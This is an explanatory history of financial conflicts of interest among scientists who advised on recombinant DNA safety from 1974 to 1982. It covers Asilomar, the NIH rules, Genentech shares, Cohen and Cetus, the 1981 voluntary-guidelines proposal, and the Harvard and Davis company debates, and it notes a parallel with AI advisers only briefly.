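# Scientists who held biotechnology shares while advising on its risks, and the same problem in AI

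## Why an adviser's shares matter

In the late 1970s and early 1980s, many of the molecular biologists who advised governments on the hazards of genetic engineering also founded, advised or owned shares in the companies that hoped to sell it. Universities, Congress, federal agencies and journals spent the following decades working out how to handle such stakes. The same problem now exists in artificial intelligence, where some government advisers and safety researchers own part of the companies whose products they assess.

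The biological cases involve recombinant DNA, which scientists make by joining pieces of DNA from different organisms. Stanley Cohen of Stanford University studied plasmids, small rings of DNA in bacteria that are separate from the main chromosome. Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) worked with an enzyme that cuts DNA at fixed points and leaves a short single strand at each end. These strands can pair with those on any other DNA that the same enzyme has cut. Cohen and Boyer could therefore open a plasmid, add a gene from another species, close the ring and put it back into a bacterium. The bacterium copies the gene every time it divides and can make the protein that the gene encodes. UCSF's *Biotech's Birthplace* (2025) likens the altered bacteria to factories for proteins such as insulin. Cohen and Boyer published the full method in 1973, and Stanford later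 patented it.

### From a pause to a rulebook

The scientists who used the technique were the first to worry about it. Paul Berg, a Stanford biochemist, had planned to put genes from a monkey virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus causes tumours in mice and hamsters, and some scientists feared what might happen if the bacteria escaped and settled in people. Berg dropped the experiment, according to Time's *Shaping Life In the Lab* (1981). In July 1974 a committee led by Berg published a letter in *Science* asking researchers to voluntarily hold off from giving bacteria new genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance, or genes from animal viruses. The committee also asked for a larger meeting and for guidelines from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of biomedical research in the United States.

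The Asilomar meeting, held in California in February 1975, had about 150 participants from 12 countries. Harris recounts in *In Pursuit of Unicorns* (2024) that the organisers kept ethics off the agenda and limited discussion to physical hazards. The participants replaced the blanket pause with a scale of risk. They rated work with bacterial DNA as low risk, work with animal viruses as intermediate, and work with the DNA of animals and other complex organisms as highest, largely because biologists knew so little about how those genes behaved. They also wanted guidelines rather than a statute, because an agency can revise guidelines as evidence comes in, while a legislature rarely revises a law.

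NIH's 1976 guidelines bound every laboratory that took federal money for recombinant DNA research. They allowed low-risk experiments on an open bench but required dangerous ones to be done in a sealed chamber that workers reached into through gloves. The strictest safeguard was a strain of bacteria designed to die outside the laboratory. The Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC) advised NIH on these rules. Time reported that NIH dropped most of the restrictions in 1980.

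For several years, expert advice did much to change the rules. In those same years, companies were forming whose prospects depended on the technique: Genentech in 1976, Genex in 1977 and Biogen in 1978.

### What counts as a conflict of interest

The usual definition of a conflict of interest comes from the political theorist Dennis Thompson, whose 1993 wording Spevick quotes in *Financial Conflicts of Interest in Biomedical Research* (2003). Thompson separates a primary interest, such as a patient's welfare or the validity of research, from a secondary interest, such as money. A conflict of interest is a set of conditions in which the secondary interest tends to have an undue influence on professional judgment about the primary one. For a scientist on a safety committee, the primary interest is sound advice about the hazard. Wanting money is acceptable in itself and becomes a problem only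 if it influences a decision that it should not affect.

In 2009 an Institute of Medicine committee adapted this wording in the National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*. The committee defined a conflict as circumstances that create a *risk* of undue influence, whether or not anyone is actually influenced. *Conflicts of Interest (COI)*, a teaching text from the US Office of Research Integrity, which deals with research misconduct, likewise treats a conflict as a feature of the situation, not of the person's behaviour.

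The committee's first reason for not waiting for proof of bias is practical. Nobody can reliably determine an adviser's motives, and a serious attempt would mean prying into private lives. Judging the advice instead works no better, because most of the people who depend on it cannot evaluate it, and those who can may find the error only after the damage is done. The public may also lose confidence even in good advice if the adviser stood to profit.

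The debate over recombinant DNA shows how hard it would be to prove that shares influenced an adviser. Time reported in 1981 that later tests suggested the feared disasters probably could not have happened. Advice to loosen the rules may therefore well have been correct, but it also suited shareholders. An observer in 1979 could not have told whether a shareholder who argued for looser rules was persuaded by the data or by the shares. The shareholder might not have known either. The National Academies cite social science research suggesting that people can be influenced in this way without being aware of it.

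A definition this broad makes it easy to accuse people, as critics have said. The National Academies' *Conflict of Interest*, the introduction to the same 2009 study, reports their arguments that real abuses are rare, that a financial tie does not prove bias, and that rules treating every tie as suspect insult honest people while ignoring ambition, friendship and intellectual loyalty. An episode from 1980 partly supports the critics. Walter Gilbert, a Harvard biologist and co-founder of Biogen, had spoken on the safety of recombinant DNA research. The US Solicitor General, arguing before the Supreme Court over whether an engineered microbe could be patented, called Gilbert "hardly an impartial observer", as Johnson recorded in *Biotechnology* (1981). That was a fair description of Gilbert's position, but it was not evidence that he was wrong about the biology.

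The committee's answer is that a finding of conflict is a judgment about a person's situation, not their character. Regulators focus on money because they can count it, unlike ambition. In *We don’t know whether conflicts of interest influence researchers* (2016), Angell, a former editor of the *New England Journal of Medicine*, completed the title with the words "but we certainly know they might".

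The National Academies grade conflicts of interest by how likely they are to sway an adviser's judgment and how much harm that could do. Influence is more likely when the stake is more valuable, the relationship is longer and closer, and the adviser has more freedom of judgment. The harm grows with the number of people the decision affects and shrinks where independent reviewers check the work. Even without considering shares, a national committee on an unfamiliar hazard does poorly on most of these counts, because thin evidence leaves its members a lot of room for judgment and their advice reaches laboratories across the country.

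### Shares, salaries and fees

According to Time, the new biotechnology companies were paying biologists $1,000 or more a day as part-time consultants in 1981, and offering scientists fresh from their doctorates $30,000 a year plus a little stock. Senior researchers were getting large stakes in the companies.

A consultant paid $1,000 for a day's work keeps the money even if NIH tightens its rules the next morning. The consultant may lose future work, so the fee still creates a conflict of interest, but that loss is limited and would come later. A shareholder loses money immediately, on every share they own, because the share price reflects what buyers expect the company to earn. A rule that delays experiments or requires expensive containment postpones those earnings.

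Equity (ownership in a company, as shares or options) gives an adviser a financial stake in decisions that affect the company, even when they aren't specifically about it. A doctor who tests a drug while owning shares in its maker has a conflict over one product, but someone who advises on the safety of gene splicing while owning shares in a gene-splicing company has a conflict over nearly everything the advisory committee discusses. It isn't always obvious which way the shares would bias the adviser, since a costly rule can help an established company by keeping out smaller rivals. But a rule that slows a young company's only technology mostly hurts that company.

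The National Academies single out equity in a small biotechnology company as a stake that can multiply in value on the result of one clinical trial, or end up worthless. Patients also seem to view equity differently from other payments. The National Academies' *Policies on Conflict of Interest* reviews studies in which people with chronic diseases read descriptions of hypothetical trials. They were more troubled when the researcher held equity in the sponsor than when the sponsor paid the researcher's costs for each participant.

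### What a tenth of Genentech was worth

Boyer and Robert Swanson, a young venture capitalist, founded Genentech in April 1976 with $500 each. On 14 October 1980 the company sold a million shares to the public at $35. According to Genentech, the price reached $88 within an hour and closed at $71.25. The company then had about 140 employees and no product on sale to the public. It had been profitable in only one year, when it earned 2 cents a share. The offering price was 1,750 times those earnings, and nearly all of it reflected profits that buyers expected in the future.

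The value of their shares surprised Genentech's staff. David Goeddel, one of the company's scientists, recalls in the DNA Learning Center's *Stock in Genentech, David Goeddel* that he hadn't thought much about the stock until rumours of the offering price went round and colleagues began multiplying it by the number of shares they held.

The same multiplication works for Boyer. Time's *Shaping the Future of Life* put his holding at $37 million near the end of 1980, with the shares at around $40, which implies roughly 925,000 shares. In a hypothetical case, NIH adopts a safety rule that autumn which cuts Genentech's value by a tenth, although in reality the rules were getting looser. The table assumes that he held the same number of shares throughout.

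| Moment | Share price | Value of about 925,000 shares | Hypothetical loss of a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offering price, 14 October 1980 | $35 | $32.4 million | $3.2 million |
| Peak that day | $88 | $81.4 million | $8.1 million |
| Close that day | $71.25 | $65.9 million | $6.6 million |
| Near the end of 1980 | about $40 | $37 million | $3.7 million |

At the closing price, the rule would have cost Boyer about $6.6 million. A consultant earning $1,000 a day would have to work full-time for about 26 years to make that much. A swing of about this size happened in early 1981, when Genentech announced that yeast cells could make interferon, an antiviral protein. The share price rose by $7, which added about $6.5 million to the value of 925,000 shares.

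These were paper values, and they were volatile. The price fell by more than two-fifths between the first day's close and the end of the year without any new safety rule to cause it, so the effect of a real rule might have been impossible to distinguish from other price changes. A shareholder could still have expected that effect. The sum shows how large the temptation was, but it is not evidence that Boyer ever slanted an opinion on safety.

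### The safeguards, from weakest to strongest

An institution that wants advice from someone with shares can do roughly six things about them.

1. Private disclosure: the adviser reports the holding to an employer or an agency, and the public never sees it. Officials cannot deal with a stake they have not heard of, so the stronger measures usually start here. The stake itself stays as it was.
2. Public disclosure: the adviser, the agency or a journal publishes the holding. Outsiders can then discount the advice, though they have to guess by how much, and the prospect of embarrassment may put some people off the stake altogether.
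3. Recusal: the adviser keeps the shares and stays out of any decision that touches them. This suits a committee that rules on one company's application at a time. With a rule for a whole industry, an adviser who recused properly would have little left to do. Agencies can also grant a waiver, which is written permission to take part anyway.
4. A cap on holdings: the adviser may own shares up to some value or percentage. Somebody has to pick the figure, and somebody has to put a price on shares that do not yet trade.
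5. Divestment: the adviser sells or gives up the shares before or during the role. This ends the exposure to the price. It does nothing about old friendships, or about the hope of new shares afterwards.
6. A ban: the institution forbids a whole class of people to own such shares, whatever each of them happens to be working on.

The order is approximate, because a very low cap is nearly a ban and a wide recusal can disrupt a committee's work more than a sale of shares would. US government ethics practice uses a shorter version, the "three-D" method of disclosure, disqualification (which includes recusal) and divestiture. The 2009 committee put eliminating a serious conflict early in its model procedure, and said that, in its experience, institutions often treat it as the last option.

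### The case for listening to the builders

One reason to hold back from strict conflict-of-interest rules is that they may leave a committee with members who have no conflicts but little knowledge. The people who understand a new technology best are often the people building it. The scientists at Asilomar believed that they understood recombinant DNA better than anyone else and could regulate themselves. Harris, who later joined an early biotechnology company, adds "probably rightly". By 1980 the pool of experts without ties to industry was also shrinking. Time magazine counted dozens of scientists who had signed up with gene-engineering firms in that year alone.

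A National Academies committee conceded that a scientist who holds the patent on a discovery may need to help design the first small trial, because the trial could be less safe without that person's knowledge. The committee wanted such cases to be exceptional. It also warned that the tradeoff is easy to misjudge, because the loss of a good expert is visible at once, while the harm from slanted advice is spread thinly and may never come to light.

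A committee has good reason to hear from an expert who holds shares, but less reason to give that expert a vote, because it can question the expert and then decide without them in the room. The best evidence for the experts' candour is the pause of 1974, which happened before they held shares. Genentech did not yet exist, and Cetus, an older company, had not taken up recombinant DNA. Herbert Boyer was among the scientists who urged their colleagues in 1973 to discuss the implications of the new technique, three years before he co-founded Genentech to use it.

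## Company founders in the recombinant DNA safety debate, 1974 to 1982

When Cohen and Boyer signed the July 1974 letter asking for a pause, neither had founded a company, but Stanford was already preparing to patent their method. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) reconstructs the sequence from university files. In May 1974 the *New York Times* reported that the two men and John Morrow, a graduate student in Berg's laboratory, had put frog DNA into bacteria, and that bacteria might one day make insulin. Niels Reimers, who managed technology transfer at Stanford, read the article and approached Cohen. Cohen hesitated, then accepted Reimers's argument that universities should not leave the profits of basic research to private industry. He submitted the invention to Reimers's office on 24 June. The letter appeared in *Science* on 26 July, and Stanford applied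 for the patent in November, shortly before the legal deadline.

Applying for a patent did not break the pause, which covered only certain experiments, but Stanford knew it looked bad. In February 1975 Reimers told a university administrator about a discussion with Stanford biochemists of how other scientists would see Stanford's motives, since it was seeking a patent while advising everyone else to "go slow". They considered whether to give the invention to an outside body, drop the patent or continue, and Stanford continued. Berg, who was organising that month's Asilomar meeting, worried that news of the patent would derail the discussion of safety. Some people at Asilomar had heard about it, but according to Yi most researchers in the field had not.

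Stanford's attorney had meanwhile asked Cohen and Boyer's co-authors to sign statements that they were not inventors. Morrow refused. He asked the two men how they could patent work that NIH had mostly paid for, and insisted that other scientists must be free to use the method. Robert Helling, another co-author, also refused, and said that any list of inventors should include Morrow, Ronald Davis and Janet Mertz. Mertz, a student of Berg's who was never named on the patent, had helped find an easy way to join pieces of DNA in 1972, but destroyed the molecules she made with it rather than put tumour-virus genes into bacteria. Yi argues that such restraint gave Cohen and Boyer their opportunity, because they worked with DNA that did not come from viruses.

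Cohen told the attorney in January 1975 that he would not gain personally from the patent, and Stanford's lawyers said the same of both inventors. Boyer soon had a larger interest in the technique. He had been thinking about making hormones in bacteria since 1974, and he and Swanson founded Genentech a year after the Patent Office accepted most of the claims in an initial decision in March 1975.

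Stanford presented the patent as a safety measure. Reimers had promised NIH in August 1974 that the university would try to prevent misuse of the invention. In June 1976, David Baltimore, an MIT biologist who had helped write the 1974 letter, chaired a session at an MIT symposium and invited Cohen to respond to a question about the patent. Cohen said that Stanford would require licensees to follow the NIH guidelines. The idea had some merit, because NIH could not compel a company that took no federal money, but a patent holder could refuse it a licence. However, Stanford did not yet have a patent to license, and a university that cancelled a licence over a safety breach would give up its own royalties. Reimers had conceded to NIH that the main safeguard was the conduct of scientists. Yi finds little evidence that patenting controlled the technology. Within days of the symposium, Cohen told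 Reimers that he would not object if Stanford abandoned the patent.

### Stanley Cohen, Cetus and the Kennedy bill

In *Science, Biotechnology, and Recombinant DNA*, an oral history recorded in 1995, Cohen (2009) recalls becoming a scientific adviser to Cetus in 1975, when the company was screening for new antibiotics. He and its other advisers urged Cetus to use recombinant DNA to make human hormones. He also asked Stanford to tell him nothing about the patent, to avoid any appearance of a conflict of interest.

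This early attempt at recusal didn't last. Scientists kept asking Cohen about the patent, and in June 1976 he learned that Stanford was considering an exclusive licence for Genentech. He asked Reimers to keep him informed after all, and objected that an exclusive licence would damage his reputation and the university's. It would also have shut out Cetus. Stanford eventually decided to license the method to many companies. That was probably the better policy, but Cohen had argued for it while advising Cetus, which stood to benefit.

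Boyer had invited Cohen to join him in Genentech. Cohen declined because he was lobbying against laws to regulate recombinant DNA research and thought that founding a company, unlike advising one, would hurt his credibility. For similar reasons, he was strict about the guidelines in his own laboratory. When he discovered that a postdoctoral researcher had requested strains of a plant pathogen without his knowledge, planning to clone its genes, he made the man leave.

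Members of Congress introduced 16 bills on recombinant DNA in 1977, according to Talbot's *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research* (1983). Senator Edward Kennedy was backing one of them. Cohen wanted to know whether bacteria could cut and rejoin DNA themselves, as he and Boyer had done in a test tube. He and Shing Chang, a researcher in his laboratory, used a plasmid carrying a piece of DNA that contained half of a gene for antibiotic resistance. If enzymes inside the living cell cut out the piece and it rejoined the other way round, the cell would have a complete gene and would survive the antibiotic. Some cells did survive, and Cohen argued that recombinant DNA was therefore not as unnatural as its critics feared.

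The experiment showed that bacteria can cut and rejoin DNA in this way, but it could not show that every combination a laboratory might make was harmless. Cohen's interviewer also asked him about a published remark by another scientist, Richard Novick, that the conditions were too artificial for the event to occur in nature. Cohen doubted the quotation and replied that he had needed a special test to detect a rare event.

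In September 1977, Cohen sent the unpublished paper to Donald Fredrickson, the director of NIH, and to Larry Horowitz, who worked for Kennedy. Horowitz consulted other scientists, who found the results persuasive, and Kennedy withdrew the bill, citing new evidence from Cohen's laboratory. When reporters asked for the evidence, Cohen told them to wait for publication, a decision he later called foolish. The research had helped to stop the bill before the public could read it, and Cohen, its senior author, was advising a company that hoped to use the technique.

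It isn't clear whether Kennedy's office knew about Cohen's tie to Cetus, or how much he stood to gain from it. Cohen mentions that he owned some Cetus stock in the 1980s, but not when he got it. In 1981, when he no longer expected Congress to act, he helped found a Cetus subsidiary. There is better evidence of what he gave up by turning down a founder's share of Genentech, which might have been worth tens of millions of dollars by the end of 1980, as Boyer's was. Cohen said in 1995 that this decision had probably been foolish. He seems to have cared more about his credibility than the money, although he kept a smaller conflict of interest through Cetus.

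### An uncertified plasmid in the insulin race

In early 1977 several groups were racing to clone the insulin gene, which meant getting bacteria to copy it. Two were at UCSF, one led by Boyer, whose work on the gene was funded by Genentech, and a competing one led by Howard Goodman. NIH required laboratories to use plasmids it had certified. Axel Ullrich, a postdoctoral researcher under Goodman, obtained a plasmid called pBR322 from Boyer's laboratory and used it to clone the rat insulin gene between 16 January and 3 March. According to Yi, Ullrich thought the plasmid was approved and did not know it still needed certification.

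The UCSF scientists discovered the breach on 4 February but kept working with the clones and showed that one contained part of the insulin gene. They eventually destroyed the clones. Their paper in *Science* described an experiment with a different plasmid, which NIH had certified only three weeks before they finished. Some people suspected that the paper did not describe what the group had really done.

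Yi does not report that Ullrich or Goodman had company shares, and Goodman was competing against Genentech. The breach is better evidence that a race can make scientists careless than that shares can. Winning would bring scientific credit and possibly a valuable patent, whether or not the winner owned part of a company. An observer who spent time in Boyer's laboratory described carelessness there too, writing that among its young scientists "it seemed almost chic not to know the NIH rules".

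Genentech found a legal way around NIH's restrictions. Cloning the human insulin gene from human DNA required a P4 laboratory, the most secure of NIH's four levels. Boyer arranged for chemists at the City of Hope hospital in southern California to build the gene from scratch. The restrictions were aimed at natural DNA, which might carry unknown genes from animals or viruses, so using an artificial gene avoided the restrictions. In 1978 Genentech and its partners produced human insulin in bacteria.

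Yi suggests that a different group might have won if restrictions had not followed Asilomar. If so, strict rules helped Boyer's company by holding back its rivals. That would be a problem for any account in which shareholders always wanted looser rules.

### The Solicitor General and Walter Gilbert

Walter Gilbert was one of those rivals. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted work at the two highest containment levels at Harvard and MIT for six months. Gilbert's team in the insulin race ended up cloning rat genes in a P4 laboratory in Britain. He therefore had reason to dislike the restrictions both as a working scientist and as a part-owner of Biogen.

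In the 1980 patent case *Diamond v. Chakrabarty*, the Solicitor General called Gilbert "hardly an impartial observer" solely because of his tie to Biogen. The Solicitor General was also arguing for one side, since the government opposed the patent and Gilbert's views on safety did not help its case. In June the Supreme Court ruled five to four that inventors could patent engineered microbes.

To show that Biogen changed Gilbert's advice, someone would need to compare his statements on safety before and after the company's founding in 1978. Johnson records the accusation but no such comparison. Gilbert later resigned from Harvard rather than give up his position at Biogen, which shows that he valued the company but is not evidence of how he judged the hazard.

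### The proposal to make the rules voluntary

By 1981 NIH had already relaxed its guidelines several times. That March, Baltimore and Allan Campbell, both members of the RAC, proposed going much further. According to *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Johnson, 1982), their proposal would have turned the guidelines into a voluntary code of laboratory practice, removed all penalties for ignoring them, and lowered the physical containment required for most experiments. It would have kept the list of prohibited experiments, but without penalties the prohibitions would have been little more than strong advice.

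In 1980 Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, used recombinant DNA in an unauthorised attempt to treat two patients with an inherited blood disease. NIH found that he had violated its recombinant DNA guidelines and the rules protecting human subjects, and restricted his grants for three years.

Berg wrote to NIH on 22 April 1981, the day before the RAC discussed the proposal, that he strongly favoured it. He quoted a letter he had sent to Baltimore the previous July, which called the hazard a "mythical possibility" and suggested replacing the RAC with simple advisory notices like those for work with dangerous microbes. He argued that six years of data and experience had removed his early concerns, that scientists who worked with viruses did not face the same requirements, and that the system used up money and the time of researchers and committee members. He now thought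 there was more to fear from "the intrusions of government" in research than from the experiments. He signed as a Stanford professor and mentioned no company.

Cohen also wrote in support that month. He argued that NIH left scientists themselves responsible for safely handling microbes known to cause disease, so it made little sense to regulate organisms that nobody had shown to be dangerous.

In April the RAC voted to set up a working group instead of adopting the proposal. The group met in June and July and opposed making the guidelines voluntary. In September Baltimore offered a compromise, which the RAC modified and put out for public comment in December. Johnson's comparison of the drafts implies that this version was still voluntary. This version also replaced the outright prohibitions with warnings against cloning toxin genes or giving microbes drug resistance they did not already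 have.

Susan Gottesman, who chaired the working group, then published an alternative that kept the guidelines mandatory for institutions with NIH funding. Certain experiments would still need advance approval from NIH or a local safety committee. In February 1982, five months after its voluntary draft, the RAC chose Gottesman's version by 17 votes to 3, and NIH issued it in April.

### What the advisers owned in 1981

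The surviving accounts show that several of these scientists had company ties, but say very little about money.

Baltimore's main tie was to Collaborative Research, a Massachusetts company. In *The Original, Original Biotech*, its founder, Friedman, says that Baltimore sat on its board and chaired its scientific advisory board for ten years, but doesn't say which ten. The Broad Institute's *David Baltimore* adds that he helped form the company Collaborative Genetics in the 1970s. Neither source gives a number of shares or a fee. He probably had a tie to a company when he proposed the change, but the value of that tie is unknown.

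Berg had opposed Stanford's patent in the mid-1970s. Cohen says that a few years later Berg and Arthur Kornberg, another Stanford biochemist, joined the entrepreneur Alex Zaffaroni in founding DNAX. Berg was therefore probably already involved with the company when he wrote to NIH, but Cohen gives neither a date nor the size of Berg's stake. Years later, Cohen was still describing a rivalry with Berg over credit for DNA cloning, so he is not a neutral witness, though he had little reason to invent Berg's role in DNAX.

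The evidence on Winston Brill, a University of Wisconsin scientist who also served on the RAC, is even more limited. Johnson describes him only as "associated with Cetus", which was setting up a laboratory in Madison, and lists the arrangement among consulting and partnership ties. That could mean a fee, shares or both.

These accounts do not record whether Baltimore, Berg or Brill told NIH about their interests, and the public could not check. In the early 1990s, the Pink Sheet's *NIH Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee Members Potential Conflicts of Interest* reported on a petition for public disclosure, on which the RAC took no formal position. The three men may have reported their ties privately, so we cannot conclude that they hid anything. No one has shown what the rules required of each of them, and Berg was writing as an outside correspondent, not as a committee member.

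### Money, evidence and dislike of government control

It is hard to see how company founders would have profited from the 1981 proposal, although financial interest is the obvious explanation for it. Most private companies followed the guidelines only voluntarily, so a company that found them too expensive could in principle have stopped. The proposal would have changed the obligations of university scientists most.

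A company could still benefit from the proposal. Some towns and states, including Berkeley, where Cetus had started, had made the NIH guidelines compulsory for everyone. Founders also did company research in university laboratories, as Boyer had. And a company that had promised to follow the guidelines might find it easier to relax its practices if universities relaxed theirs first. But by July 1981 NIH had exempted most work with *E. coli* K-12, a laboratory strain used in about 80 per cent of recombinant DNA experiments, so much of what a shareholder could gain from the proposal was already on the way.

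The more direct conflict of interest arose from the RAC's dealings with companies. By 1980 companies such as Genentech and Eli Lilly were voluntarily sending it their plans for large-scale production, and its members had to decide whether to meet in private to protect trade secrets. Even if every member had been right about the biology, one with ties to a competing company could have learned something valuable from those plans or had a reason to delay them.

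New safety evidence explains a good deal of the pressure to relax the rules. At a workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts, in June 1977, experts agreed that K-12 was harmless and that adding recombinant DNA could not make it cause disease. Biologists then discovered that genes in higher organisms contain interruptions, which bacteria seemed unable to process, so a stray animal gene was less likely to work inside a bacterium. NIH began funding experiments to measure the risks. At the end of 1978, it also added 14 members to the RAC, six of whom were not biologists. The broader committee continued to loosen the rules, which suggests that shareholders were not the only people persuaded by the evidence.

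But the Falmouth conclusion concerned only one strain of one bacterium, while Baltimore and Campbell wanted a voluntary code for the whole field. Evidence that most experiments are safe is a good reason to lower their containment levels, but it does not settle whether scientists who ignore the remaining rules should face a penalty. Gottesman's working group had access to the same research and still wanted mandatory guidelines.

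On that question, dislike of government control seems to explain more. Berg said as much in his letter. Cohen voted against the consensus statement at Asilomar in February 1975 and spent the next few years opposing legislation. He complained that "guidelines" was the wrong word for rules that scientists had to obey if they wanted their grants. Scientists also preferred to regulate themselves before most of the companies existed, as they showed at Asilomar by choosing guidelines over a law.

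Founding a company may still make someone who already distrusts regulators less willing to question that view. Berg's change of mind is especially hard to interpret because he came to believe the hazard was imaginary in the same few years that he joined a commercial venture. The scientists probably argued for lower containment mainly because of the evidence, and for voluntary rules largely because they disliked regulation. Money may have strengthened both positions, but no document shows that it changed anyone's advice.

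### What other scientists thought, and what happened next

One way to test the financial explanation is to look at scientists not known for company ties, who were divided in the early years. Before NIH issued the 1976 guidelines, the microbiologist Roy Curtiss warned that scientists who did recombinant DNA experiments might appear to have a vested interest in the rules, even without shares. He wanted NIH to hear from a wider group. In 1977 the biologist George Wald and the immunologist Macfarlane Burnet backed a coalition that feared commercial pressure would weaken the guidelines. The biochemist Erwin Chargaff accused scientists of interfering with evolution out of ambition and greed.

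Others who had urged caution changed their minds. Maxine Singer, an NIH scientist, had co-signed the 1973 letter that first asked the National Academy of Sciences to examine the hazard. According to the ethicist LeRoy Walters, who served three terms on the RAC and wrote the foreword to Fredrickson's memoir, by early 1979 she was concerned that NIH was relaxing the rules too slowly. Two years later, representatives of the local safety committees, which enforced the guidelines in universities, asked for the K-12 exemption.

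Scientists could therefore favour looser rules without owning shares, but fewer people supported making the rules voluntary. Fredrickson and Ray Thornton, the former congressman who chaired the RAC, wanted to relax the requirements and keep the committee, and 17 of the 20 members who voted chose mandatory guidelines. Walters notes that some of the Asilomar organisers who had called for the RAC's creation later wanted to abolish it. This roughly fits the idea that company ties pushed some scientists further than their colleagues, but the group is too small, and its members' beliefs, careers and investments overlap too much, to prove it. It would help to know the finances of Campbell and of the 20 members who voted.

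The optimists were largely right about the laboratory hazard. Talbot, of NIH, wrote in 1983 that scientists had made millions of recombinant DNA clones in thousands of laboratories over ten years, and that nobody had demonstrated an actual hazard. Much of that work was done under mandatory rules, so the record cannot show that a voluntary code would have been equally safe in 1976. But NIH relaxed the rules rapidly in the early 1980s, and Walters wrote in 2000 that the research had turned out to pose no unique dangers. He estimated that Asilomar and the RAC had delayed it by two or three years at most, and thought the caution had been reasonable given what scientists knew at the time.

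Those reassuring results came mainly from contained laboratory work. By the early 1980s, according to *Governing Heritable Human Genome Editing*, attention was turning to the deliberate release of engineered organisms into the environment. Work with a weakened strain that could barely survive outside a laboratory showed little about the risks of a microbe a company had designed to live in a field.

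## Harvard, Davis and the first university rules, 1980 to 1982

On 9 October 1980, five days before Genentech first sold shares to the public, Harvard's president, Derek Bok, sent the faculty a memorandum about a biotechnology company that Harvard might partly own. Mark Ptashne, a Harvard molecular biologist, wanted to start a gene-engineering firm, and the university held patents on his work. According to Time's *Research vs. profit at Harvard*, the plan centred on a gene-splicing technique from his laboratory that could produce interferon. The company would get the rights to use the patents, and in return, Johnson records, Harvard would own 10 per cent of it. Harvard would also collect royalties on some of the patents and lend its name to the search for investors, but invest no money.

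### The case for and against a Harvard company

The main attraction was income. Inflation was raising Harvard's costs, and Genentech's first day of trading soon showed how much an early stake in such a company might be worth. The company might also benefit the public by developing patents that nobody else would have used. But *The Ptashne Fiasco*, published in The Harvard Crimson in June 1981, leaves little doubt that the income mattered more. Otto Solbrig, a biologist on the Faculty Council, said of the administrators that "they saw dollar signs and got excited".

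Most of the objections were about effects within the university. Harvard decides who gets tenure, laboratory space and a lighter teaching load, and if it owned part of a professor's company, it would have reason to favour that professor. Some of the faculty already thought Ptashne was getting special treatment, because Harvard had not helped Walter Gilbert launch Biogen. Professors might neglect their students for business. If two professors proposed similar companies, Harvard would have to choose between them, and if a company failed, people would associate the failure with Harvard.

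Johnson cites a reply from the *New England Journal of Medicine* that favouritism was not unique to business, since professors who brought in large grants already had influence over appointments. That is true, but promoting a professor does not make a grant more valuable, whereas it might raise the value of shares in the professor's company.

Harvard presented the plan badly. Daniel Steiner, its general counsel, had written the memorandum, nine single-spaced pages on "technology transfer" (the movement of discoveries from universities to the market) that never named Ptashne. Peter Lange, a political scientist on the Faculty Council, complained that administrators either called the company independent or stressed Harvard's influence over it, depending on which suited their argument. The faculty discussed the plan in late October, and many professors left the meeting confused.

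On 17 November Bok announced that Harvard would not take the shares. The Harvard Crimson's *Of Professors and Money* (1980), an editorial published the following week, attributed the decision to hostile reactions from the faculty, the press and other universities. Bok called the obstacles surmountable and said Harvard might consider a similar venture in which it owned no stock. The editors replied that Harvard would still take a share of the profits in exchange for its patents and face many of the same conflicts.

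The accounts of this debate do not mention anyone objecting on safety grounds. Yet Harvard had to make its own laboratories follow the NIH guidelines, and a tenth of a gene-splicing company would have given it a financial interest in how strict those guidelines were. Ptashne founded the company, Genetics Institute, without Harvard that autumn. By the following year, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Ptashne DNA Firm Requests Lab Space*, ordinances restricting DNA experiments and local protests about the hazards had disrupted its plans. If Harvard had gone ahead, it would have owned shares in a company that local safety rules were delaying.

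Other universities took company money without owning shares. Stanford's biochemistry department rejected a proposal like Harvard's and instead charged companies $12,000 a year to send people to a seminar, receive one visit from a faculty member and discuss research on campus.

### Gilbert leaves Harvard

Bok returned to the subject in a 30-page annual report in the spring of 1981. Barrett reported in *The University's Role* that Bok warned of "real and severe" dangers to academic values from commercial partnerships between universities and their professors, and recommended patent licensing and consulting instead. By then the faculty was reviewing its own rules.

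In late September 1981 the Faculty Council recommended that professors spend no more than 20 per cent of their time on outside commitments and report them to a new Committee on Conflicts of Interest. The full faculty adopted a conflict-of-interest policy in October. In June 1982 Joseph's *Coming to Grips With Biotechnology* reported that professors could consult for one day a week, or 20 per cent of a working week, and had to tell the dean about their outside work.

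Harvard also had an informal rule that no professor could help run a company from day to day. Henry Rosovsky, the dean, said that a professor could be a director but not an operating officer. Gilbert was chief executive of Biogen and had tried to combine this with his professorship, but he admitted that "you can't do both at once". In March 1982 he announced that he would leave Harvard, and his resignation took effect on 1 July.

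The rule concerned Gilbert's job at Biogen, not his shares. He could have stayed at Harvard if he had stepped down as chief executive and kept his stake, but he would still have had the financial tie that the Solicitor General had objected to in 1980. Ptashne, who had founded a company but left its management to others, remained a professor and chaired his department.

Being a company director could have different consequences at different campuses of the University of California. Herbert Boyer was a director and vice president of Genentech and kept his post at UCSF. At Berkeley, professors were not supposed to be company directors while holding a full professorship. Edward Penhoet, a Berkeley biochemist who had just founded a company, asked to become an adjunct professor, which meant giving up tenure and part of his salary.

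### Allied Chemical and Calgene

Raymond Valentine, a plant geneticist at the University of California, Davis, had represented agricultural research at Asilomar in 1975. While others debated the hazards, he spoke about "molecular farming" and suggested that recombinant DNA might let more plants get nitrogen from the air, as some do with help from bacteria in their roots. According to UC Davis' *Nothing ventured, nothing gained*, he later proposed a non-profit institute that would put its royalties back into research. Administrators told him the idea was not relevant to agriculture, and one senior administrator was nervous about conflicts of interest.

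Davis faced a much harder conflict of interest. In 1980 Norm Goldfarb, whose family had invested in Genentech, approached Valentine about starting a company. They founded Calgene, with Valentine as vice president for research and development. Valentine had also spent about two years helping the university negotiate a five-year, $2.5 million grant from Allied Chemical for research into how living things fix nitrogen. Johnson writes that Valentine set up Calgene's non-profit forerunner during those talks. Shortly after the talks ended, Allied announced that it had bought 20 per cent of Calgene.

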